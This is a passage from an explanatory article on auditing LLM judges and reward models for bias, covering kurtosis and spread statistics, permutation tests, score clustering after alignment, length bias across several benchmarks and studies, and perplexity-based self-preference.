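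Finally, estimates of kurtosis are noisy. For normal data the standard error is about √(24/n), which is 0.49 for 100 outputs, 0.15 for 1,000 and 0.05 for 10,000. Even for the judge that always picks the value nearer zero, it takes about 520 pairs for the chosen group's excess kurtosis of 0.43 to reach two standard errors. Heavy tails make this worse. Vidmar and Vratanar drew 100,000 samples of each of three sizes from five distributions, including a lognormal with a true excess kurtosis of about 111. When they plotted skewness and kurtosis together for the lognormal, the region that held 80% of the estimates was far from the true point, even with 1,000 values per sample.

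The errors are also lopsided, so the usual margin of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable. A symmetric triangular distribution has lighter tails than a normal one, with an excess kurtosis of −0.6. In samples of 30 from this distribution, about 15% of Vidmar and Vratanar's estimates were above zero, which would suggest tails heavier than normal, but almost none were below −1.2, which is equally far from the true value. They advise against reporting kurtosis routinely and agree with an earlier author that a reliable estimate requires thousands of values.

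### Better summaries of spread

The auditor can avoid most of these problems by measuring spread directly. The simplest measure is the variance of the rejected values divided by the variance of the chosen values. This ratio is 4.5 for the judge that picks the value nearer zero, 1 for the judge that picks the larger value and 3 for the judge that kurtosis missed. Outliers still affect it, though much less than they affect kurtosis.

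A quantile range is less sensitive to outliers. The interquartile range, for example, is the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the values, and adding one value of 20 to 1,000 outputs hardly changes it. For the judge that picks the value nearer zero, it is 0.75 for the chosen group and 2.10 for the rejected group, a ratio of 2.8. For the judge that picks the larger value, it is 1.11 in both groups. Because the interquartile range ignores the outer half of the data, it can miss a judge that penalises only extreme lengths. A range that holds the middle 90% or 95% would be more likely to detect that preference.

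*L-moments* are a compromise that summarises a distribution with averages of ordered values instead of powers. The L-scale, which measures spread, is half the average gap between two randomly drawn values. The L-kurtosis is based on random groups of four values. It is the average gap between the largest and smallest values minus three times the average gap between the middle two, all divided by four times the L-scale. It is 0.123 for a normal distribution and rises only to 0.15 in the example with one value of 20 among 1,000. L-kurtosis can replace ordinary kurtosis as a measure of tails, but it can't replace a comparison of spread because it also ignores scale.

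Kurtosis is still useful here because it affects how noisy a variance estimate is. The standard error of a variance is larger than it would be for normal data by a factor of about √(1 + excess kurtosis / 2), which is about 2 when excess kurtosis is 5.9. The textbook F-test for comparing two variances assumes normal data, so it would produce many false positives on raw lengths like those above.

### Testing by swapping labels

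A permutation test does not assume normality. If the judge's verdicts have nothing to do with length, the longer answer in any pair was as likely to win as the shorter one, and swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" would give an equally plausible log. The auditor first computes a summary, such as the variance ratio, for the real log. A program then swaps the labels in each pair with probability one half, recomputes the summary, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled logs with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

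With six pairs, there are only 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the labels, so the auditor can check them all. In the invented pairs, the squared distances from 200 words add up to 2,400 for the chosen answers and 50,400 for the rejected ones, a difference of 48,000. The chosen answer is closer to 200 words in every pair, so any swap makes the difference smaller. The real labelling is therefore the most extreme of the 64, and the p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016, the smallest that six pairs can give.

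The test works for any summary statistic, including kurtosis, and an outlier does little harm because it is also present in every shuffled log. Because the pairs are kept together, differences between prompts can't produce a false positive. Those differences can still hide a real effect, so centring by prompt remains worthwhile.

When pairs share answers, the program should shuffle the lengths among each prompt's answers and leave the verdicts unchanged. In UltraFeedback, for example, the four answers to a prompt make up to six pairs, and each answer appears in up to three of them. Flipping a separate coin for every pair would treat these overlapping comparisons as independent evidence.

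A small p-value shows that the verdicts are related to length, but not what form the relationship takes. A purely directional judge can produce a small p-value when the pool is skewed, so the rank replacement described earlier is worth doing before the test.

### Kurtosis in research on preferences

A limited literature search found no study that computes the kurtosis of a feature separately for chosen and rejected outputs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares the two groups using means, medians, histograms and box plots. Its chosen answers have a mean length of 956 characters and a median of 739, compared with 940 and 716 for the rejected ones. In both groups the mean exceeds the median by more than 200 characters, which suggests a long upper tail, so the kurtosis of these raw lengths would mostly reflect the longest answers.

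*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports kurtosis for preferred responses, but for a different distribution, the range of possible rewards its model infers for each response. The paper treats high kurtosis as a sign of a sharper, more confident prediction, a reading that Westfall rejects. Two normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 have the same kurtosis, even though they represent very different degrees of confidence. The paper also reports the variance, which distinguishes them.

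Kurtosis has been applied most thoroughly to judges' scores. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied score clustering, which they call numerical bias, and suspected that alignment causes it. Alignment here means the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer.

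Sato and colleagues compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2) before and after alignment. The models rated translations in seven language pairs, with 1,000 translations each, and grammar corrections in three datasets of about 3,400 to 3,800 items. They also rated word difficulty in nine languages. The researchers asked each model to score every item from 0 to 9 and collected ten answers. They discarded answers that weren't numbers, moved out-of-range numbers to the nearest limit and averaged the results. They then computed the excess kurtosis of these averages over each dataset and their correlation with human scores, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none.

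After alignment, the scores often clustered around 8. The most extreme case was Gemma on English–German translations, where the kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128.17 and the correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. A judge that used only two scores would reach a kurtosis of 128 by giving one score to about 992 of 1,000 translations and the other score to the remaining eight.

The effect varied by task and model. Kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar and in 30 of 36 for word difficulty, but in only 15 of 28 for translation. For translation, it rose on all seven language pairs with Gemma, five with Mistral, two with Llama and one with Qwen. Translation accuracy improved in 24 of the 28 combinations, and all four declines were with Gemma.

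The low kurtosis values before alignment also don't show that the unaligned models were good judges. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have given scores more or less at random, since they follow instructions poorly. Averaging ten random scores produces a nearly normal distribution. If a model picked each score from 0 to 9 with equal probability, its averages would have an excess kurtosis of −0.12.

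### Does high kurtosis mean a worse judge?

Sato and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and accuracy for both translation and grammar. They suggest that developers without human scores could use kurtosis to choose between judges.

The paper's published figures support the correlation. Recomputing it over the 28 aligned translation results gives −0.60, if Qwen's kurtosis on English–German is 4.21. (The main table lists 21.05, the same as Llama's, but two later tables list 4.21.) The correlation does not depend on Gemma's kurtosis of 128 on English–German, since leaving out that language pair gives −0.64. The word-difficulty results, for which the paper reports no correlation, give a weaker −0.47.

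Individual results fit less neatly, as a selection from the aligned models shows.

| Language pair | Human scores, kurtosis | Gemma, kurtosis | Gemma, correlation | Llama, kurtosis | Llama, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1.48 | 128.17 | 0.08 | 21.05 | 0.35 |
| Estonian–English | −1.24 | 11.64 | 0.37 | −1.09 | 0.66 |
| Nepali–English | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.95 | 0.45 |
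| Romanian–English | −0.16 | 2.73 | 0.59 | −1.45 | 0.77 |

Gemma had a higher kurtosis and was much more accurate on Romanian than on Nepali. Llama's kurtosis of −1.45 on Romanian is lower than the −1.2 of a flat distribution, which suggests its scores formed two groups, one high and one low. Such grouping is also a form of clustering, yet Llama's correlation of 0.77 is among the best in the study.

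The kurtosis of human scores also varies, from −1.24 for Estonian to 1.48 for English–German. A perfect judge would reproduce those values, so low kurtosis can't be the right target for every dataset. The human scores may also explain part of the correlation between judges' kurtosis and accuracy. English–German has the highest human kurtosis of the seven pairs and the lowest average accuracy among aligned judges. If most translations are about equally good and a few are bad, a high correlation with human scores will be hard for any judge to achieve, and an unbiased judge will give many similar scores.

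Comparing judges on the same dataset removes this problem, and the suggestion then does better on translation and grammar. In seven of the ten datasets for those tasks, the aligned judge with the lowest kurtosis was also the most accurate, and in two more it was within 0.01 of the best. But on word difficulty it was the most accurate in only three of nine languages, one of them a tie, which is close to what a random pick from four models would achieve.

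Four models is also a very small sample. Much of the success on translation comes from Qwen and Llama having lower kurtosis and higher accuracy than the other two on every language pair. Qwen was already the most accurate model, or tied for most accurate, on all seven pairs before alignment, when its kurtosis was ordinary, so it may be a better judge for reasons unrelated to clustering. On all three grammar datasets, Mistral had the highest kurtosis, but Llama was the least accurate.

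### Why not variance?

In a footnote, Sato and colleagues say they prefer kurtosis to variance and the interquartile range because they want to measure concentration around specific values, not overall narrowness. The distinction is a good one, because a judge that gave every answer a slightly different score between 7.5 and 8.5 would produce scores with a small variance but no clustering on any value. But kurtosis doesn't measure concentration on specific values either, as four invented judges show.

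| Scores given | Excess kurtosis | Share with the most common score | Chance that two answers tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten scores equally often | −1.22 | 10% | 10% |
| Half 2, half 8 | −2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% 2, 90% 8 | 5.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1% 2, 99% 8 | 95 | 99% | 98% |

The judge that uses only two scores equally often is less clustered, as measured by kurtosis, than the judge that uses all ten. The large values in the last two rows depend on the rare exceptions. If the last judge gave the exceptions a 7 instead of a 2, its kurtosis would still be 95. If it gave every answer an 8, its scores would be as clustered as possible, but their variance would be zero and their kurtosis undefined.

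The share of the most common score is a more direct measure than kurtosis. Kurtosis describes only a whole dataset, so Sato and colleagues use a version of this share to find which items attract the dataset's most common score. For each item, they count how many of the ten sampled scores match it. On English–German, three of the four models repeated this score more often for text that was easier to predict. On grammar, all four repeated it more often when the correction had changed more of the original words, with correlations from −0.15 to −0.34 between word overlap and repetition.

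The chance of a tie is the most useful figure for an audit of preferences. It is the sum of the squared shares of all the scores, which is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 in the third row. If the developer breaks ties at random, that judge's scores decide only 18% of random pairs, so even an absolute preference appears weaker than it is. An auditor who has the scores can avoid this by excluding tied pairs.

### Spreading the scores out

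Sato and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the clustering. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's sampled answers more varied, lowered the kurtosis, especially for the most clustered models. But the models were most accurate at their default settings.

Calibration gives less weight to scores that the judge uses more often than human raters do. On English–German translation, it reduced Mistral's kurtosis from 52.9 to 3.4, but the correlation with human scores also fell, from 0.20 to 0.15. On the English grammar data, Llama's kurtosis fell from 3.5 to 1.0 and its correlation from 0.18 to 0.02, which made its scores almost useless even though its kurtosis had improved. Calibration did make Llama and Qwen slightly more accurate on translation.

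Sato and colleagues' preferred remedy is to change the score range in the prompt from 0–9 to 1–5 or 1–100. Multiplying the scores by a constant wouldn't affect kurtosis, so any change in kurtosis has to come from the model using the new scale differently. Gemma's correlation on English–German rose from 0.08 to 0.14 on the 1–100 scale, which is still very poor. On the English grammar data, Mistral improved from 0.25 to 0.33 on both alternative scales, although its kurtosis was 1.95 on one and 12.09 on the other. Gemma's accuracy stayed between 0.43 and 0.45 while its kurtosis ranged from −0.58 to 5.38.

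The range evidently affects some judges, but these results give little reason to think that lower kurtosis makes a range work. Sato and colleagues call the remedy heuristic and task-specific, and recommend tuning the range on validation data. Tuning requires human scores, which a developer could also use to measure accuracy directly.

### Where the clusters come from

One possible cause is that models favour certain numbers whatever the task. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested this by asking five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for random integers. Llama and Prometheus (a model trained for judging) favoured the highest numbers, while Qwen and Mistral often produced 1. These preferences changed with the range of scores and when a description of the judging task came before the request.

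Asato and colleagues then corrected for these tendencies during judging by lowering the probability of each score that the model overproduced as a random number and raising the probability of the others. They measured accuracy by Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. With the task description included, the average over the five judges rose from 0.62 to 0.72 for rating how similar two sentences are, and from 0.34 to 0.38 for rating summaries. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Without Llama, the average rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. The baseline, a calibration method used by Sato and colleagues, lowered the average slightly on all four tasks.

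The correction did little on the task closest to preference judging, which was rating the helpfulness of model answers from 0 to 4. Every judge except Prometheus gave most answers a 3, while human raters used 4 most often. But the models were not strongly biased toward 3 when generating random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. A general bias toward certain numbers therefore can't explain why the judges' ratings cluster at 3.

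The wording of the prompt also affects scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) rescored the same answers after small changes to the instructions, with the temperature set to 0 to minimize random variation. Listing the scoring criteria from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of scores from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed about 46%, but this also gives the judge new information, so not every change is an error.

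Li and colleagues describe each judge's tendencies by counting how often it gives each score. An auditor can use the same counts to calculate the share of the most common score and the chance of a tie. Since the scores depend on the prompt, the auditor should use the developer's exact prompt.

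## Length distributions

Longer answers often win, but they also tend to contain more, so the effect of length is hard to interpret. Most of the usual displays also can't show whether a judge's preference keeps rising with length or peaks at some length.

### Four displays

The most familiar plot overlays histograms of the chosen and rejected lengths, so an auditor can compare their centres, spreads and tails. If the model prefers a middle range of lengths (a band preference), the chosen bars are taller in the middle and the rejected bars are taller at both ends. Differences between prompts blur both histograms and also obscure comparisons of variance.

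A histogram of within-pair differences keeps the pairing. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the rejected length from the chosen length, which cancels any length the prompt adds to both. The pool of answers determines the size of each difference, and the judge controls only its sign. If two answers have 120 and 200 words, the difference is +80 or −80, depending on which answer wins. The six invented pairs from earlier give +130, −90, −130, +80, −90 and +100, with a mean of zero and three values on each side, so the histogram does not show the judge's strong band preference.

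The share of pairs in which the longer answer wins reduces this histogram to one number and ignores the size of the gaps, so it can contradict the mean difference. If the chosen answer is 10 words shorter in 90 pairs and 200 words longer in another 10, the chosen answers are 11 words longer on average, although the longer answer won only 10% of the time.

Finally, the auditor can plot the win rate, or a reward model's average score, against length and look for a hump.

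Plotting win rate against length can reveal that a judge prefers a particular length, even when that length is away from the middle of the range. Suppose lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 500 words and the judge always picks the answer closer to 400. An answer's win rate rises from 0% at 100 words to 50% at 300 and 100% at 400, then falls back to 50% at 500. Without this curve, the judge could appear to prefer longer answers in general, because the longer answer wins 87.5% of pairs and chosen answers are on average 117 words longer than rejected ones.

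### A small gap in HH-RLHF

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset records human choices between two replies in a conversation, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* gives mean lengths of 956 characters for chosen entries and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of 16 characters, or about three words. Most differences within pairs are close to zero, but a few are very large in both directions.

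The paper describes this as a modest preference for length. However, the concentration near zero shows only that the paired replies had similar lengths, and annotators could still have cared a great deal about small differences. The strength of preference implied by a mean difference of +16 characters depends on the typical gap between paired replies. If the average gap is 100 characters, the longer reply wins 58% of the time, weighting each pair by its gap. If the average gap is 400 characters, the longer reply wins 52% of the time.

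HH-RLHF stores the whole conversation in both entries of a pair, and it is unclear whether the paper's average lengths include the shared turns. If they do, the shared text inflates both means and both spreads but cancels out in the difference between the means. The 16-character difference is therefore more reliable than the means of 956 and 940.

Length predicted the annotators' choices better than this small gap suggests. Adding it as an input to a text-only reward model raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 72% to 75%. (Adding a toxicity score raised it to 78%.) The model could combine length with the text, so a longer reply might raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another. A preference for lengths within a certain band, or groups of annotators with opposite tastes, could also make length a useful predictor despite a small average gap. The experiment doesn't distinguish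 between these explanations.

### Training data with longer winners

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) plots the within-pair length differences in the training sets of several language-model judges. In most of these sets, the chosen answer was longer more often than not. Park and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4, which wrote most of the preferred answers and tends to write at length. The gap may therefore come from GPT-4's style rather than from labellers preferring longer answers. A judge trained on the data can still learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

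To see how far judges rely on such shortcuts, Park and colleagues assembled test cases in which the wrong answer has an attractive surface feature. Seventeen of the cases concern length, and each judge saw them in both orders, for 34 judgements. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time, Llama 3 70B 62% and the specialised judge AutoJ 12%. Llama 2 Chat 70B and PandaLM, another specialised judge, were wrong every time. Reward models' accuracy ranged from 12% to 47% before any correction. These cases show that length can outweigh correctness for many judges, but the researchers looked for cases that fool judges, so the error rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary pairs.

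Park and colleagues also examined how the size of the length gap affects accuracy. They trained a judge from Llama 3 8B on 268,000 preference pairs and tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark of answers that either follow or miss an instruction. When they grouped the pairs by the length of the bad answer relative to the good one, length appeared to affect accuracy once the bad answer was more than twice as long. This suggests a threshold below which length matters little. But the pairs in each group also differ in other ways, so harder questions could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

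Their remedy was to add 8,504 training pairs in which the rejected answer contains an error but has an appealing style and is often longer. These pairs made up only 3% of the enlarged training set, so a histogram of its length differences would hardly have changed. Yet average accuracy on LLMBar's four adversarial subsets rose from 64% to 76%. On the length cases, the judge improved only from 26 to 29 correct out of 34, which could be chance. A reward model that received the new data through a different procedure improved from 14 to 28.

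An auditor can't infer a judge's preferences from the length histogram of its training data, because a few thousand pairs that set style against correctness can matter more than their share of the histogram suggests. Park and colleagues warn that such data may also introduce the opposite bias and recommend it only as a supplement.

### Reward models that lean in opposite directions

RewardBench, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), allows a rough comparison between answer pairs with large and small length gaps. Three of its chat subsets pair a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, taken from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

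On AlpacaEval's leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo's answers average about 2,050 characters and Alpaca 7B's about 400. Tülu 2 70B's average about 1,420 and those of the older davinci-003 about 310. Llama 2 Chat 70B's and Guanaco 13B's answers are almost equal in length, at about 1,790 and 1,770 characters. The table gives the share of pairs in which four reward models preferred the stronger model's answer.

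| Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo over Alpaca | Tülu 2 over davinci-003 | Llama 2 over Guanaco (similar lengths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 99% | 97% | 41% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, HH-RLHF | 95% | 97% | 64% |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 9% | 25% | 65% |

The DeBERTa model almost always picks the better answer when that answer is several times longer, but does slightly worse than chance when the lengths are similar. The two Qwen models do best on answers of similar length and usually reject the stronger model's answer when it is much longer. These pairs differ in quality as well as length, so the table is only suggestive, but a general difference in skill between the reward models can't explain why the ranking of the subsets reverses.

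One possible explanation is how the Qwen models' scores are calculated. They come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. An answer's implied score is proportional to the log of its probability under the trained model minus the log of its probability under the original model. Both logs are sums over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the trained model assigns each token a probability 1% lower than the original did, a 100-token answer loses about 1 point before scaling and a 500-token answer loses about 5, so the score strongly favours the shorter answer.

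Work on reward models more often reports a preference for long responses than for short ones. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between output length and reward. An auditor should still test for both preferences, since a model like Qwen1.5 0.5B would pass a test for verbosity bias alone.

### When longer answers deserve to win

A length gap isn't an error if the longer answers are better. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long answers in five tasks. For four of them, GPT-4o scored the answers against criteria it had written for each prompt. The researchers then paired a chosen answer with three lower-scoring ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to agree that the chosen answer was better than all three. For the fifth task, mathematical reasoning, a rule-based check labelled correct solutions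 as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. The table gives lengths in tokens.

| Task | Mean, chosen | Mean, rejected | Range, chosen | Range, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 327–4,129 | 258–3,075 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 200–3,332 | 200–6,053 |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 569–8,387 | 200–32,723 |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 520–10,631 | 200–32,692 |
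| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 775–36,545 | 385–32,677 |
| **All tasks** | **3,208** | **2,741** | **200–36,545** | **200–32,723** |

Huang and colleagues overlay the length histograms for chosen and rejected answers and find that most answers in both groups are between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, with more rejected than chosen answers at the short end. They caution that this doesn't necessarily indicate a verbosity bias, because long-form tasks call for detail and longer answers often contain more useful information.

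The mathematics results are a reason for caution in treating a length gap as judge bias. Those labels don't depend on a judge's taste, yet the chosen solutions are still 5% longer on average. In the other tasks, the chosen answers are 33% to 55% longer. Some of that gap may come from a bias of GPT-4o and Gemini, and some may arise because the longer answers are better, but the histogram can't separate the two. The sources of the answers also differ, since many chosen answers come from large commercial models and most rejected ones from smaller models.

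Pooling can also easily distort an overlay, as the benchmark shows. The overall means weight every prompt about equally, and on that basis the chosen answers are 17% longer. An auditor who pooled all the outputs would count three rejected answers per prompt in every task except mathematics, where there is one. The long mathematical solutions would then make up 29% of the chosen group but only 12% of the rejected group. The rejected mean would fall to about 1,980 tokens, and the chosen answers would appear to be about 60% longer, with no change in any verdict. Weighting each rejected answer by one third in the other four tasks prevents this.

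### Longer winners in clinical comparisons

Expert judges also tend to favour longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons in which more than 730 clinicians from over 28 countries judged 13 language models' answers to clinical questions. The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, which Elhassan and colleagues interpret as a verbosity bias.

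For 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who gave the verdict had also rated both answers. The clinician had rated the winner no higher than the loser on harmlessness in 46% of these comparisons and on accuracy in 39%. In about 20%, the winner had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria.

These figures are less alarming than the paper's title. The winner was rated safer in 54% of comparisons, equally safe in 42% and less safe in 4%, so most of the 46% are ties. When the ratings differed, the safer answer won about 93% of the time. The true agreement could be lower, because one clinician supplied both the verdict and the ratings, and choosing a winner may have influenced the ratings.

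Clinicians gave a failing grade for harmlessness to 50% of long answers and 23% of short ones. But answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often, and difficult cases probably call for longer answers. The comparison pools all prompts, so it doesn't show that the longer of two answers to the same question is more dangerous.

Elhassan and colleagues then measured how well different features predicted the verdicts, using a statistic that is 0 for a useless model and approaches 1 for a perfect one. The safety ratings (accuracy and harmlessness) scored 0.55, and the surface features scored 0.59. All the features together scored 0.73, about 0.18 more than the safety ratings alone and about 0.14 more than the surface features alone. Most of the predictive power was common to both groups.

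The surface group combined length with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, so the effect of length alone is unknown. Completeness is also questionable as a surface feature in medicine, because an answer that omits a warning sign can harm the patient.

### Is there a preferred length?

None of these studies shows that a judge prefers answers near a particular length. This is weak evidence against such a preference, because most of the published comparisons couldn't reveal one. A mean gap or a win rate for the longer answer is compatible with a preferred range of lengths centred above most answers in the pool. Park and colleagues track bad answers as they become longer than good ones, but they measure this as a ratio. A ratio of 2 can mean 100 words against 50 or 2,000 against 1,000, so their test can't locate a preferred length.

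In the chat task of *Long-form RewardBench*, chosen answers run from 569 to 8,387 tokens and rejected ones from 200 to 32,723. Rejected answers also extend further at both ends in the writing task. These ranges are weak evidence of a preference for a middle band of lengths, because there are three times as many rejected answers, which makes extreme values more likely. The longest rejected answers in three tasks also lie just below 32,768 tokens, a common limit on a model's output, and may come from models that repeated themselves until they reached it. Any sensible judge would reject such answers, whatever length it preferred.

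A fitted curve is better suited to showing whether reward keeps rising with length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, estimates the relationship between reward and length with local regression. For each length, the method fits the rewards of outputs with similar lengths and gives the nearest ones the most weight. It doesn't assume that the curve keeps rising, so a plateau or a peak can appear if the data contain one. It then treats the curve as bias and subtracts it from each reward. Across 33 reward models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 3 points on average. That gain shows that length was distorting some of the rewards, but not whether the curve rises steadily or bends, since a correction can improve accuracy in either case.

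Anyone drawing such a curve has to choose how wide a range of lengths to average over. A narrow range gives a jagged curve, and a wide one flattens any peak. For example, the judge described earlier deducts a point for every 50 words above or below 200. If the auditor averages over answers within 50 words of each length, the estimated score at 200 words is −0.5 instead of 0, and a narrower peak could disappear. The quadratic regression described earlier avoids this choice but assumes the curve is a parabola, so it is sensible to use both methods.

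A peak in a judge's scores at some answer length doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Very short answers may leave out what the user needs and very long ones may ramble, so an accurate judge's scores could rise and then fall with length. To attribute the peak to bias, the auditor needs to compare answers of equal quality but different lengths, for example by editing their length while keeping their correctness fixed.

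### Comparing models at equal length

Benchmarks need some way to stop models from winning by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use a regression. AlpacaEval asks a language-model judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. The regression predicts each verdict as

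log-odds of winning = model term + instruction term + φ × tanh(d / s).

Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function rises steeply around zero and levels off near 1 and −1, so extra length has little further effect once an answer is already much longer. The instruction term accounts for how some instructions suit one model better than the other. After fitting the regression, the researchers set d to zero and calculate the win rate the model would have had with answers of equal length.

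Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.61 = 0.81 and the raw win rate is 69%. With d at zero, the log-odds are 0.2 and the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

Dubois and colleagues checked the correction by asking the baseline model to be more concise or more verbose. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

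The formula assumes a directional preference, because tanh(d / s) always rises with d. It can therefore miss a band preference, in which the judge favours answers near a certain length. If a model's answers are sometimes much shorter than the baseline's and sometimes much longer, and the judge penalises both, the two effects cancel in the estimate of φ. The regression then shows no length effect and attributes the losses to the model's quality. An auditor who suspects a band preference could add a term for the distance from the preferred length.

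AdapAlpaca, which Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) propose in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, replaces the regression with matching. It compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length interval. A 350-word answer, for example, might be compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words. This requires several reference answers per instruction, but no assumption about how length affects the judge.

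Matching answers and references by length controls for length but doesn't measure the judge's preference for it. If every comparison is between a 350-word answer and one of similar length, the results can't show whether the judge would have preferred 100 words or 800. The length intervals used for matching also have to be narrow, because a 390-word answer can still benefit from its length against a 210-word reference. And a reference that a model stretched or compressed to fit an interval may be worse than one it wrote freely, which would inflate the score of the model under test.

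An auditor can control for length in an existing log by keeping only pairs of similar length and then testing for other biases, such as a preference for bullet points. Most pairs in HH-RLHF differ little in length, so this would discard relatively few of them.

### Length and information

Both corrections leave open whether a benchmark should remove the whole effect of length. If an answer is longer because it covers two more side effects of a drug, treating its length as a bias removes credit it deserves.

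Hu and colleagues split the win rate into two components. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. In their controlled experiments, length influenced the judge's verdicts by changing the information mass. On this account, much of what looks like length bias is a preference for more information rather than more words.

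Information mass is measured with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the whole answer is, given the question. Suppose a 200-token answer averages 2 bits per token, or 400 bits in total. Adding 200 tokens of new material at the same rate brings the total to 800 bits. Adding 200 tokens that repeat earlier sentences, at perhaps 0.2 bits each because a reader could guess them, brings it only to 440. Both additions double the length, so a length histogram can't distinguish them, but a judge that rewards information should favor the new material far more.

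Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful content. A string of random letters has high entropy because it is hard to predict, but it has no useful content. An irrelevant digression can also have high entropy. Information mass therefore helps separate padding from new material, but it can't show whether the new material is worth reading.

The two components are not fully separate in practice. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. If every claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims contains at least one error 18% of the time, and an answer with 30 claims 45% of the time. A judge that penalised any error heavily would then favour shorter answers, and one that mainly rewarded coverage would favour longer ones, even if neither responded to length itself.

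## Predictable and familiar text

People who worry that judges have narrow taste are usually thinking of familiar writing, such as expected phrases, stock plots and well-known jokes. Testing for this requires a measure of how predictable a text is. Information mass comes close, but it grows with length. Dividing an answer's total unpredictability by its number of tokens removes most of that growth.

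### The surprise score

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise score is

S = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | prompt, all tokens before t),

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the tokens of a four-token answer had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their negative logs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and S is 1.15 nats per token. Many papers report perplexity, which is e^S (here 3.2) and ranks texts in the same order. The score depends on which model computes it, since a contract is more predictable to a model that has seen many contracts.

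In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) report that they at first made the mistake of scoring stories without their prompts. Without a prompt, the first few tokens have very high surprisal because nothing yet indicates what the text is about. This raises the per-token average far more in a short story than in one with hundreds of tokens. One of their stories consisted of the single word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats per token, about three times the average.

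In an audit, this error can make one bias look like another. If the missing prompt adds 8 nats to the opening of every answer, the score of a 20-token answer rises by 0.4 and that of a 400-token answer by 0.02. A judge that simply favours long answers would then appear to favour predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed this by putting the prompt in front of the story and averaging over the story's tokens only. An opening sentence still has less context than later ones, so it's sensible to control for length as well.

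### Early evidence on judges

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) investigates why language-model judges favour their own answers, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that each contain two models' answers and a human vote. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

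The researchers suspected that a model favours its own text because that text is easy for it to predict. They tested this on six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, sorting pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and comparing how often the model and the human voters picked the first answer. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer clearly more strongly than the human voters did. These four behaved much the same whether or not a pair included their own answer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, added later, also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

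This is suggestive, but the explanation is untested on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to compute its perplexity. The comparison also doesn't hold length fixed.

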